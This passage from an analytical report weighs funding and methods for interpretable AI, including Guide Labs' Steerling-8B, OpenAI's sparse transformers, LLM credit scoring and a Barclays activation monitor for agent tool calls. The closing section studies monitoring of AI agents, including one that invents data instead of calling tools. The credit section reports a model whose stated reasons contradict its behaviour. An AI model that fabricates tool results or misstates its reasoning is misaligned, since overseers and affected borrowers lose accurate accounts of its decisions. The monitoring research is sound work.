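A team led by the company Charles River Analytics received one contract, worth close to $8 million over four years (Daigle, 2017, *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*). *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes what the team had learned by the end of the programme. Explanations had to be closely tailored to the situation. Many AI agents that had learned by trial and error and seemed to perform well were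 so brittle that the researchers could not usefully explain them. People also formed badly wrong ideas about how an AI worked, and often kept them.

The first lesson suggests that g is low. If an explanation has to suit a particular user and task, one that works for a loan officer may need a lot of redesign before it helps a doctor, and even more before it helps an engineer checking a frontier model. The lesson about wrong ideas probably carries over better, because it is about people rather than one kind of model.

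DARPA's programme led to further work. The agency planned to spend $25.6 million in 2020 on Assured Autonomy, which it described as an outgrowth of that programme. Assured Autonomy was about proving that learning systems stay within safety limits. DARPA could fund this work without waiting for a customer, but a supplier of credit models has no reason to pay for a follow-up project that mainly helps makers of autonomous vehicles.

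Even so, the explainable AI programme made up only about 5% of DARPA's spending on AI research, which was about $486 million in 2020, judging by *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. In Europe, a group of national research agencies called CHIST-ERA paid for 12 explainable AI projects in 2019, and the EU funded two schemes to train young researchers in the field, according to *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (2021).

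### Investors' money

Companies that work on language model interpretability have raised money mostly from technology investors. The table compares recent funding rounds with the estimate for the three sectors.

| Source of money | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Three protected sectors, middle estimate | $4 million a year | Interpretability research useful elsewhere |
| Guide Labs, December 2025 | $9 million | Interpretable language models |
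| Goodfire, April 2025 | $50 million | Tools for studying neural networks |
| Goodfire, February 2026 | $150 million | The same, plus designing models |
| TypeSafe AI, October 2026 | $870 million | A model that automates decisions |

Guide Labs built an 8-billion-parameter language model with human-readable concepts in its design. The company says such models are needed in areas including credit scoring and healthcare (Chowdhry 2025, *Guide Labs*). Its $9 million in funding equals about two years of funding at the middle estimate for all three sectors. Venture-capital firms supplied most of that money, so the protected sectors have so far helped Guide Labs mainly because investors hope they will become a market.

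Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, announced its latest funding round in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The round valued the company at $1.25 billion. The amount raised was larger than the high case for a year of research in all three sectors, although Goodfire will presumably spend it over several years.

Anthropic took part in the earlier round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* reports that Amodei explained the investment by calling mechanistic interpretability one of the "best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. He presented it as necessary for developing powerful AI responsibly and did not mention banks or hospitals. So a frontier laboratory was willing to pay for this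 research for its own reasons, without a duty to explain.

TypeSafe AI has attracted far more money by selling decisions without explanations. Its model, Jev, outputs probabilities that the company calls "calibrated decisions", according to UA.News' *TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at a $7.5 bln valuation*. Calibration means that if a model gives 100 loans a 20% risk of default, about 20 of them default. A lender would value that, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular applicant that risk. The company says a third of the Fortune 500 already use Jev, a figure UA.News took from a TechCrunch report. This suggests that many large firms will buy an opaque model for decisions if it is fast and reliable.

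### Frontier laboratories and data centres

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion the same month. Axios later reported a figure near $70 billion for OpenAI, citing unnamed sources. Annualised revenue scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year, so it can overstate what a company will earn if growth slows.

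On the lower figures, the two companies together bring in about $105 billion a year. The high case for the protected sectors is 0.1% of that, and the middle estimate is 0.004%. Anthropic alone could exceed the high case by spending 0.2% of its revenue on interpretability. The laboratories don't seem to publish what they spend on it, but matching the high case would take only a small team by their standards.

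Capital spending is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and equipment, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the high case in under an hour and a half and of the middle estimate in about three minutes. Little of this money goes on research into how models work, so the total mainly shows how quickly the incumbent regime is expanding.

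Banks and hospitals are also customers of the frontier laboratories. If a bank chose Claude over a rival because Anthropic could explain Claude's answers better, the bank's whole contract would give Anthropic a reason to fund interpretability. The formula counts only spending on specialised decision models, so it leaves this out. The effect could eventually be larger than the whole estimate, but there is little evidence yet that banks choose language models on this basis.

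### Is money the right measure?

Small groups built some of the best interpretable models. The explainable boosting machine and RiskSLIM took good ideas and careful work on real data, but far less money than a frontier model. A few million dollars can pay for a lot of such research. Protected sectors also supply things a laboratory can't easily buy, such as patients' records, doctors who can spot a dangerous pattern, and regulators who reject bad explanations.

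Revenue can also grow without adding much experience. By the end of September 2026, 84 lenders had joined a programme to adopt one of FICO's newer scores. All 84 use the same model, so they add much less experience than they would if each built its own.

The experience curve can also include learning from outside the niche. Suppose each doubling of the number of models built cuts cost by 20%, for both interpretable and mainstream models. Let dₙ be the number of doublings in the niche and dₘ the number in the mainstream. Mainstream cost then falls to 0.8^dₘ of its starting level.

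An interpretable model can learn from both. Let t be the weight of niche experience and m the weight of mainstream experience, each between 0 and 1. The cost of an interpretable model for mainstream use is multiplied by:

0.8^(t × dₙ + m × dₘ)

Dividing this by the change in mainstream cost shows whether interpretable models are catching up:

change in relative cost = 0.8^(t × dₙ − (1 − m) × dₘ)

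Below 1, interpretable models are getting cheaper relative to mainstream ones. Above 1, they are falling behind, even if their own cost is dropping.

Suppose the number of interpretable models quadruples, which is two doublings, while the number of mainstream models grows sixteenfold, which is four doublings. A quarter of the niche's experience is useful, so t = 0.25. If interpretable models can use 90% of what the mainstream learns, their cost relative to mainstream models is multiplied by 0.8^(0.5 − 0.4), or 0.98. If they can use only half, it is multiplied by 0.8^(0.5 − 2), or 1.40, because interpretable models become 43% cheaper while mainstream models become 59% cheaper.

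The table gives the change in relative cost for other weights, with the same growth in both markets.

| Weight of niche experience | m = 0.5 | m = 0.75 | m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| t = 0.25 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| t = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| t = 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

When m is 0.5, interpretable models keep pace only if everything the niche learns is useful in the mainstream. When t is 0.25, the niche would need eight doublings to keep up, so it would have to build 256 times as many models as it has now. Raising m by 0.1 helps as much as tripling the size of the niche. A developer who wants interpretable models to catch up should therefore probably start by making them compatible with mainstream tools, chips and training methods.

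Additive models do poorly by that standard. They benefit from cheaper computing and better software, but not much from advances in training language models. Guide Labs' approach should have a higher m because its model is a language model and can use many of those advances. Methods for studying an existing frontier model may have the highest m, provided they still work as the model gets bigger.

This extended curve is only an illustration. Nobody has estimated t or m, and the 20% learning rate comes from solar panels and other manufactured goods. Like the basic curve, it assumes that experience causes costs to fall. It also treats t and m as fixed, although a new method could change either suddenly, and it leaves out accuracy, regulation and research done without production.

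The formula also leaves out the starting cost gap. If an interpretable model costs twice as much as a mainstream one today, it would still cost 1.96 times as much after the favourable case with m at 0.9. Two doublings are much easier for a small niche than for a large one, because going from 10 models to 40 takes only 30 more. A young niche can therefore make fast progress on very little money until it runs out of new customers.

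## Whether the knowledge carries over to language models

Developers of language models can borrow at least one idea from credit scorecards, ending a calculation with a sum that a person can read. Guide Labs has built an 8-billion-parameter language model this way, and the company's own tests suggest that the design causes a fairly small loss in performance. But the sum covers only the last step of the calculation, and most of the people, money and tools behind the model came from outside credit, medicine and government.

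### From columns to words

A loan application has named columns, and each column means the same thing for every applicant, so an additive model can fit a separate curve for missed payments. Text has no such columns, and a language model receives it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The meaning of each token depends on the others. For example, "missed" counts against an applicant in "missed two payments", counts in their favour in "never missed a payment", and is irrelevant to the loan in "missed the bus".

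Additive models can include pairs of inputs, but pairs help little with text. The pneumonia model had only about a thousand possible pairs. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which makes about 5 billion possible pairs, and the meaning of many phrases depends on more than two words. A language model must also score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, whereas a credit model produces one score.

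Lenders solve a smaller version of this problem when they preprocess payment records. A readable sum for text needs a similar step to turn a passage into named quantities. No analyst could define those quantities by hand for every subject people write about, so a neural network has to estimate them.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues showed how to do this for images in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named and then computes its output from them. To train one, developers need data labelled with both the concepts and the final answer.

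One test used X-rays of arthritic knees. The network first estimated signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, then used them to grade severity. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network that goes straight from the image to the grade.

A radiologist can also correct a model like this. Suppose it calculates severity as the score for bone spurs plus twice the score for narrowing, with both scores between 0 and 1. It estimates 0.2 for spurs and 0.8 for narrowing, so severity is 1.8. A radiologist who sees obvious spurs can change the 0.2 to 1, which raises severity to 2.6 without any retraining. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made the predictions more accurate.

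The method's weakness is that a concept can carry information beyond what its label describes. A radiologist would see no difference between a spur score of 0.61 and one of 0.62, but if developers train both steps together, the second step may learn to use such small differences as a code for the patient's age. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called leakage, in 2021. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from Guide Labs (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. A lender should worry about a concept labelled "unstable income" that also encodes ethnicity.

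Developers can reduce leakage by training the second step on the true labels, which contain no hidden information. But this makes the model less accurate if the labels leave out something that affects the answer. Without a complete list of concepts, developers have to accept some leakage or some loss of accuracy, and a complete list is impossible for general text.

### Early attempts with text

Sun and colleagues built concept bottlenecks into language models that classify reviews and news stories. Their models were roughly as accurate as ordinary ones, but the tasks were easy to describe with a short list of concepts. For news, the concepts included world affairs, sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a general-purpose model.

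Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, do without a list. They give every word several fixed vectors, which often correspond to different senses of the word, and add these up to predict the next word. A Backpack model with 170 million parameters performed about as well as an ordinary one with 124 million, so the readable structure took noticeably more parameters for similar performance. People also have to study the vectors before they can name them.

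Aya Ismail, who later co-founded Guide Labs, worked on a compromise with colleagues at the drug company Genentech. Their generative models combined labelled concepts with a second set of unlabelled ones for everything the labels missed. A penalty during training discouraged the two sets from encoding the same information. They later applied concept bottlenecks to language models for proteins. Steerling-8B uses the same compromise for ordinary text.

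### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, in February 2026. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and first fills in the ones it can predict most confidently, whereas most language models write one token after another.

Nobody had labelled the concepts in a trillion tokens of text, so the company built a system called Atlas to do it:

1. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. An existing language model from the French company Mistral then wrote about 500 million tags for them.

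2. Software grouped similar tags into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a description. They range from broad topics such as politics to narrow ones such as Mediterranean cuisine, and include matters of style such as sarcasm.

3. A smaller model learned to recognise these concepts, and the company ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

In a small study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had suggested. The names seem sensible, but the labels on each passage could still be wrong. Guide Labs checked the labels mostly with another language model, and counted a label as correct if the concept was at least minimally present.

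At each position in the text, the main network produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the context. An ordinary language model converts this directly into a score for every token. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

hidden state = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The labelled concepts come from Atlas. The model finds the discovered concepts, about 100,000 of them, during training. One responds to British spelling and another to the word "you" in six languages, according to *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief executive (Adebayo, 2024, updated 2026). The residual is whatever remains after the labelled and discovered concepts.

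Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends on the text, and a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The last step of the model is linear, so the contributions to a token's score simply add up. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, define the contribution of concept c to token y as:

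C(c, y) = a × (v · w)

Here a is the concept's strength, v is its direction and w is the list of weights for token y. The dot means multiplying v and w entry by entry and adding the results, which gives the effect the concept would have at full strength. To keep explanations short, the current model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts for each token.

### One word's score

Suppose the model is completing a letter that begins "We refused your loan because of your", and the next word can only be "debts" or "income". The numbers are invented.

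| Part | Strength | Effect on "debts" | Contribution to "debts" | Effect on "income" | Contribution to "income" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household debt (labelled) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Formal letters (labelled) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Unnamed concept (discovered) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.2 | | 3.0 |

The total for "debts" is 1.2 higher than the total for "income", so "debts" is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as likely, which gives it a probability of 77%. If someone removes the household debt concept, the totals fall to 1.5 for "debts" and 2.1 for "income", and the probability of "debts" drops to 35%. They can work this out from the table without running the network again, just as a doctor can delete the asthma term from an additive model and know exactly what will change.

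However, the sum is exact partly by definition. Guide Labs calculates the residual by subtracting the concepts from the hidden state, so the three parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. The breakdown is informative only if the residual matters little. The company encourages this by randomly suppressing the residual during training.

Concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions in the main version of the model, according to Madsen and colleagues. That figure includes the discovered concepts, so the share from concepts that started with a human-readable name must be lower. Guide Labs reports in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But smaller models trained without a residual performed badly enough that the company decided to keep one. The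 2025 design that Ismail and colleagues describe had no residual, so Guide Labs has since accepted a less complete explanation in return for a better model.

Removing a concept cleanly is also harder than the table suggests. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been making them less likely. The researchers now lower the scores of only the words that the concept promotes. They also push the hidden state away from the concept in earlier layers. This suppresses the concept more thoroughly, but nobody can then predict the result from the final sum alone.

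Adding a concept was difficult at first. In a test with 72 concepts, a language model judged how well Steerling-8B's text expressed each concept and how well it read. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave a combined score of 1.16 out of 2, compared with 1.02 for adding it internally. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers tried to activate them. Extra training raised the internal method's score to 1.15, about the same as prompting had scored before that training.

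Adebayo reports a more impressive result for safety, where suppressing the relevant concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. These figures also come from the company, and 29% would still be far too high for a product that patients or borrowers use.

### What the readable sum costs

Guide Labs' main evidence that this approach could work for larger models is a scaling study. The researchers trained autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, and diffusion models, with and without the concept module. They did this for a range of sizes and compute budgets, found the best result at each budget, and fitted a power law:

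lowest loss = A × C^α

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, C is the computation used in training, and A and α are constants. A more negative α means extra computation reduces loss more.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's web summary of its technical report, reports that models with concepts improved at the same rate as those without and stayed a small, constant distance behind over a thousandfold increase in compute. The table doesn't quite match this. With a thousand times more compute, the autoregressive model's loss would fall by 34% without concepts and 38% with them, and the diffusion model's by 31% and 39%. The gap would therefore shrink, and if the trend continued, the models with concepts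 would eventually be better.

Madsen and colleagues think the smallest models with concepts did unusually badly, which makes later progress look faster than it is. The concept module makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling-8B, and they expect it to make up less than 1% at frontier scale. The study is good evidence that the penalty for using concepts did not grow over the range they tested, but weaker evidence of how large it would be in a frontier model.

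The researchers also used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's loss. They predicted 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than expected. The forecast was fairly close, and much closer than the 2.25 predicted by a simpler formula. But it only compares Steerling-8B with other models that have concepts. To measure the penalty at this size, Guide Labs would have to train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same data.

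Guide Labs instead compared Steerling-8B with existing models from other developers. The table shows average benchmark scores before and after training to follow instructions. The company took the other models' scores mostly from published reports, and the two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Training compute | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
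| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other six models, all of which used more computation. It beat only LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, although Guide Labs says it beat the models with comparable budgets. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, scored ten points higher with about twice the computation.

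The results after instruction training were worse. Steerling-8B scored 26% below the average of the other five models and 21 points behind LLaDA, whose training settings Guide Labs had largely copied. It is hard to know how much of this gap comes from the concepts. The researchers attribute some of the earlier weaknesses to ordinary mistakes, such as blanking out too much of the text late in training and including too little mathematics and code, so a second attempt might do better. None of these models is close to the frontier of 2026.

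### Do larger models become easier to read?

Guide Labs also claims that its models become more interpretable as they grow. Its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes four measures that improved with compute. Larger models were better at detecting labelled concepts and at keeping them separate from the discovered ones. With more training data, the words each concept promotes fit the concept's name better. The concepts also accounted for a larger share of the model's scores.

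These measures only make sense for a model with a concept module, so they can't show that Steerling-8B is easier to understand than an ordinary model. A model can also score well on all four while its concepts leak.

The evidence for better separation is mixed. The measure is a penalty for overlap, so lower is better. A forecast based on compute alone was 2.16 for Steerling-8B, and the model scored 1.55, which Guide Labs presents as better than expected. But a more detailed forecast, which fitted the small models more closely, was 0.62. Instruction training then raised the penalty to 2.86. Good separation in a small model therefore doesn't guarantee it in a finished product.

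### A readable last step

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This is wrong for the final score, which is a sum of contributions and changes when one is removed. It is much harder to answer the similar objection that about 96% of the parameters are outside the concept module and determine how strong each concept is.

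Suppose the main network infers an applicant's ethnicity from their name and, as a result, strengthens a concept labelled "credit risk". If the bank refused the application, the explanation would list credit risk as the reason. Removing a concept for ethnicity from the final sum would not change the decision, because the name had already affected the credit risk concept. The bank could therefore have discriminated even if its explanation matched the arithmetic perfectly.

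Guide Labs does not seem to have replied to the post directly. The closest thing to a reply is in the technical report, where Madsen and colleagues distinguish predicting the effect of changing a concept from describing everything the concept encodes. They accept that leakage can spoil the description while the prediction stays correct. They also write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

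The company's method for tracing concepts back to the input is a partial answer. As Ismail and colleagues describe it, the method gradually changes a word from a blank to its real value and adds up the effect on a concept's strength. This might reveal, for example, that a surname had raised the credit risk concept. Steerling-8B is trained on millions of blanks, so a blank is a more natural starting point for it than for most language models. But the method also uses mixtures of a blank and a word, which the training described in the report doesn't seem to include. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would show which words mattered but not what the network did with them.

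Guide Labs is less careful in its claims about training data. It says in its release announcement that users can trace an output to the data that "drove" it, but according to its technical report, the system only finds similar passages and does not establish that they caused the output. This difference matters to a bank investigating a bad decision.

Nobody seems to have tested these explanations independently. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) uses Steerling-8B to study why its answers to health questions become more overconfident after it is given examples that recommend action. The paper accepts the model's concept contributions without testing whether they are accurate. The concepts that changed most were mostly about procedures and general reasoning, not medicine, which suggests that a doctor who wanted a medical reason might get a list of general ones.

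Outsiders could test the model properly because Guide Labs published its weights and code. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running it on a small desktop computer. Researchers could secretly train a copy to refuse loans to people with certain surnames, then ask others to find the fault using only the concepts. The scaling study would be harder to check because that would require training many new models.

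### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried to make the whole calculation easier to follow, rather than just the last step. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers, the networks behind most language models, while forcing most of the connection weights to be zero. Each neuron was therefore connected to only a few others, instead of the usual thousands.

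They then gave the models simple tasks and removed every part that a task did not need. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. In the remaining circuit, one neuron detects that there is a quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later part of the network then copies the type of the opening mark. A person can follow this process from beginning to end, which nobody can yet do for a concept in Steerling-8B.

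On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. But the models were tiny, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability. That is far too much for a frontier model. Steerling-8B's concept module, by contrast, adds only about 4% to the model's parameters.

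Gao and colleagues also trained links between sparse and ordinary models, so that a sparse model might help explain an existing one. Their results were preliminary. If the links worked for large models, OpenAI could study the systems it already sells without replacing them.

### Where the methods, people and money came from

Demand from regulated sectors played no obvious part in OpenAI's project. The company paid its own researchers, who built on earlier neural network research. Steerling-8B's origins are harder to trace.

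| | Steerling-8B | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Concept bottlenecks, with medical images among the first tests | Research on circuits and sparse networks |
| People | Interpretability researchers, some with experience in drug research | OpenAI researchers |
| Money | Mostly venture capital | OpenAI |
| Customers | Lending and medicine among the intended markets | None needed |

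Medicine contributed to the methods by supplying knee X-rays with the expert labels that Koh and colleagues needed. But doctors had labelled those images for arthritis research, not because a law required hospitals to explain an AI system. Madsen and colleagues also cite Rudin's argument for interpretable design in high-stakes decisions, but they do not appear to use any software or data that lenders developed for additive models.

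Most of Steerling-8B's other components came from mainstream AI. It uses a transformer and OpenAI's token vocabulary. Atlas relies on models from Mistral and Alibaba, and the instruction training follows recipes from LLaDA and OLMo. The protected sectors contributed an idea and some early test problems, but very little of what was needed to make the idea work at this size.

Adebayo has a closer personal link to credit. His master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *FairML* (2016), was about auditing models that decide who gets credit, insurance or jobs. He then co-wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which found that some popular explanations of image models hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the models' weights. Classmethod connects that result with Guide Labs' decision to build interpretability in from the start. Unfair lending may therefore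 have helped interest him in the field, but his career was mostly in research. Guide Labs likewise describes its team by their research experience and published papers.

Guide Labs relied mostly on venture capital, although its main training run was fairly cheap. The run used 320 graphics processors for about 21 days, or 161,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $320,000, excluding staff, labelling and experiments. The middle estimate of what the three sectors spend on widely useful research would cover about a dozen such runs a year. Lenders and hospitals could probably afford work like this, but there is little sign that they fund it.

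Credit, medicine and government matter most as possible customers, and Guide Labs' 2024 launch announcement mentioned lending and medicine. But the company does not seem to have named a lender or hospital that uses Steerling-8B to make decisions. A lender that bought it would also have to explain how the model set the strength of each concept. That would require the kind of research OpenAI is already doing without such customers.

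## General-purpose models enter the protected sectors

Banks, hospitals and governments are adopting general-purpose language models before they are interpretable. The models come with citations, activity logs and test results, which seem to satisfy most buyers. The customers who pay to look inside neural networks are so far mainly biologists and the frontier laboratories, and they do so mostly for reasons other than a duty to explain.

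### What buyers get instead

Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025. It connects Claude to a firm's own files and to data suppliers such as S&P Global, and links claims in its answers to their sources. An analyst who reads that a company's debts rose 12% can open the accounts and check. The link doesn't show why Claude gave the debts more weight than the company's sales, but this hardly matters for investment research, because nobody has a legal right to an explanation of an analyst's low opinion of their shares.

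OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare followed in January 2026. It cites medical papers and guidelines, and gives hospitals logs of how staff use it. OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria from 262 physicians. Hospitals can learn from the results how often the model gives good answers. In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA proposes that developers show roughly the same thing.

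General-purpose AI companies have offered American federal agencies prices that no specialist could match. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the agencies, announced that OpenAI would charge each one $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, Google charged 47 cents an agency for Gemini, and xAI later offered Grok for 42 cents. By comparison, Amsterdam spent roughly €500,000 on one readable model for welfare applications. The comparison is partly unfair, because a chatbot doesn't decide welfare claims, and an agency has to pay people to build anything more ambitious with it. But officials who already have ChatGPT will probably start with it when they want a new system.

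In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, keep people in charge of it and offer a way to appeal. Agencies can meet all of these requirements with an opaque model.

British financial firms have similar ideas. At a forum run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, members discussed how to make generative AI explainable, according to the AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They defined explainability by outcomes, such as whether a system behaves as intended, and their example relied on human review, adversarial testing and documented decisions. Under that definition, a bank could call a language model explainable even if nobody knows how it works inside. Members also complained that banks often have to treat generative AI as high-risk under the Bank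 of England's model rules, and suggested taking safeguards into account. That would make opaque models cheaper to use. The American bank guidance of April 2026 does not cover generative AI.

Human sign-off is probably the weakest of these substitutes. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made every final diagnosis, but biased models still misled them. Testing the models would have been more likely to catch the bias.

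### Language models as credit scorers

A lender could go further and have a language model estimate the risk of default. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models the details of LendingClub loans and asked how likely each borrower was to repay. The models had not been trained on the data. For comparison, they trained LightGBM, a form of boosted trees, on about 317,000 of the loans.

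The table gives each model's AUC and the average size of the SHAP contribution from four facts about the loan.

| Model | AUC | Sub-grade | Grade | Annual income | Length of loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.73 | 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 | 0.046 | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

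The language models relied most on LendingClub's own rating from A to G. LightGBM gave more weight to the finer version, from A1 to G5, and also used the length of the loan, which had almost no effect on the language models' predictions. Averaging the predictions of LightGBM and Gemma gave an AUC of 0.70, so Gemma added nothing useful.

AlMarri and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated reasons matched their behaviour. They asked each model whether a particular fact would help or hurt an application, then compared the answer with the effect estimated by SHAP. All three models' answers about the sub-grade matched SHAP's estimates. All three also answered that a high ratio of debt to income would hurt, but SHAP suggested that Gemma, the most accurate of the three, counted high ratios in the applicant's favour. A refusal letter based on Gemma's account could therefore list debts as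 a reason for refusal when they had actually improved the applicant's score.

AlMarri and colleagues write in their abstract that such explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, but they found only one clear mismatch in six comparisons. They asked the models about each fact in general, so the answers are better evidence of the models' assumptions about lending than of what led them to refuse a particular person. The SHAP results are also estimates from only 250 loans. Even an occasional reversal would still be a serious problem for a lender that has to give accurate reasons.

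SHAP also took about 440 runs of the model per applicant in this study. A lender could easily do that many runs with boosted trees, but with a language model, the explanation would take hundreds of times as much compute as the decision.

A newer model did no better when Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, asked it to judge home-equity borrowers from FICO's 2018 competition. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was right 50.7% of the time on a test where half the applicants were risky. It called about 81% of all applicants risky. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the task was hard and miss the model's tendency to reject applicants.

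Neither study tested a leading model, and both used language models for a task they are not especially suited to. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025), a review of 60 papers, describes the main attraction of language models as their ability to use text, such as analysts' reports and company disclosures, which a conventional scorecard can't use. For ordinary loan applications, lenders have little reason to replace their current models. Accuracy does more than the law to keep language models from replacing them, but it favors both random forests and scorecards.

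### Barclays looks inside the model

Banks are more likely to use language models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database search or a payment system. If an agent invents a balance instead of looking it up, everything it does afterwards can be wrong, and the bank may not notice until it reads the logs.

Two quantitative analysts at Barclays, Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, have tried to catch such mistakes before the agent acts. Earlier research on finance was more exploratory. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, for example, studied where GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, directed its attention when they asked it to spot violations of fair-lending law. The Barclays monitor, which Tatsat and Shater describe in a May 2026 paper that is also called *Beyond the Black Box*, works like this:

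1. Just before the agent acts, the monitor records the activations (the numbers passing through the network) at several layers, and averages them over the last 32 tokens.

2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, converts the activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero at any one time.

3. A logistic regression uses the features to estimate the probability that the task requires a tool.

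4. A second regression estimates whether the next tool call would be low, medium or high risk.

5. The bank decides what to do with the estimates. It might pause an agent that needs a tool but is about to answer without one.

The third step adds up the model's internal features the way a credit scorecard adds up facts about an applicant, so a bank's validation staff would find it familiar. In one example, the estimate was 88% when a user wanted Tesla's income statement and 20% for a follow-up that needed no new data.

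Tatsat and Shater tested the monitor on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. It correctly identified whether a step needed a tool 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the activations contain a useful signal. But for GPT-OSS, the monitor missed 267 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and raised false alarms on 225 of the 966 that didn't.

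The monitor's risk estimates were 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS, but labelling every call low-risk would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 tool calls were low-risk. The monitor caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and labelled 17 of the other 20 low-risk. A bank might not need it to estimate risk, because the researchers assigned the risk levels using keywords. Once an agent proposes a call, ordinary software could apply the same keywords without looking inside the model.

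A simpler version without the autoencoder was more accurate on the same kind of data. Tatsat and Shater keep the autoencoder because an auditor can see which features triggered a warning. A language model wrote the labels for these features, and they are sometimes helpful. For Gemma, the strongest sign of a risky call was a feature for usernames, passwords and authentication. For GPT-OSS, the strongest signs that the model needed a tool were features for numbers and for legal language, from which an auditor would learn very little.

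The trade publication Risk.net covered the project under the headline *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (2026), which overstates what the system does. The monitor predicts whether a task needs a tool and how consequential the call would be, not whether an agent is trying to escape its instructions. Tatsat and Shater also haven't shown that the features control what the agent does. When they removed the ten most important features, the monitor's predictions changed on four of ten GPT-OSS steps, but they did not check whether the agent would have behaved differently.

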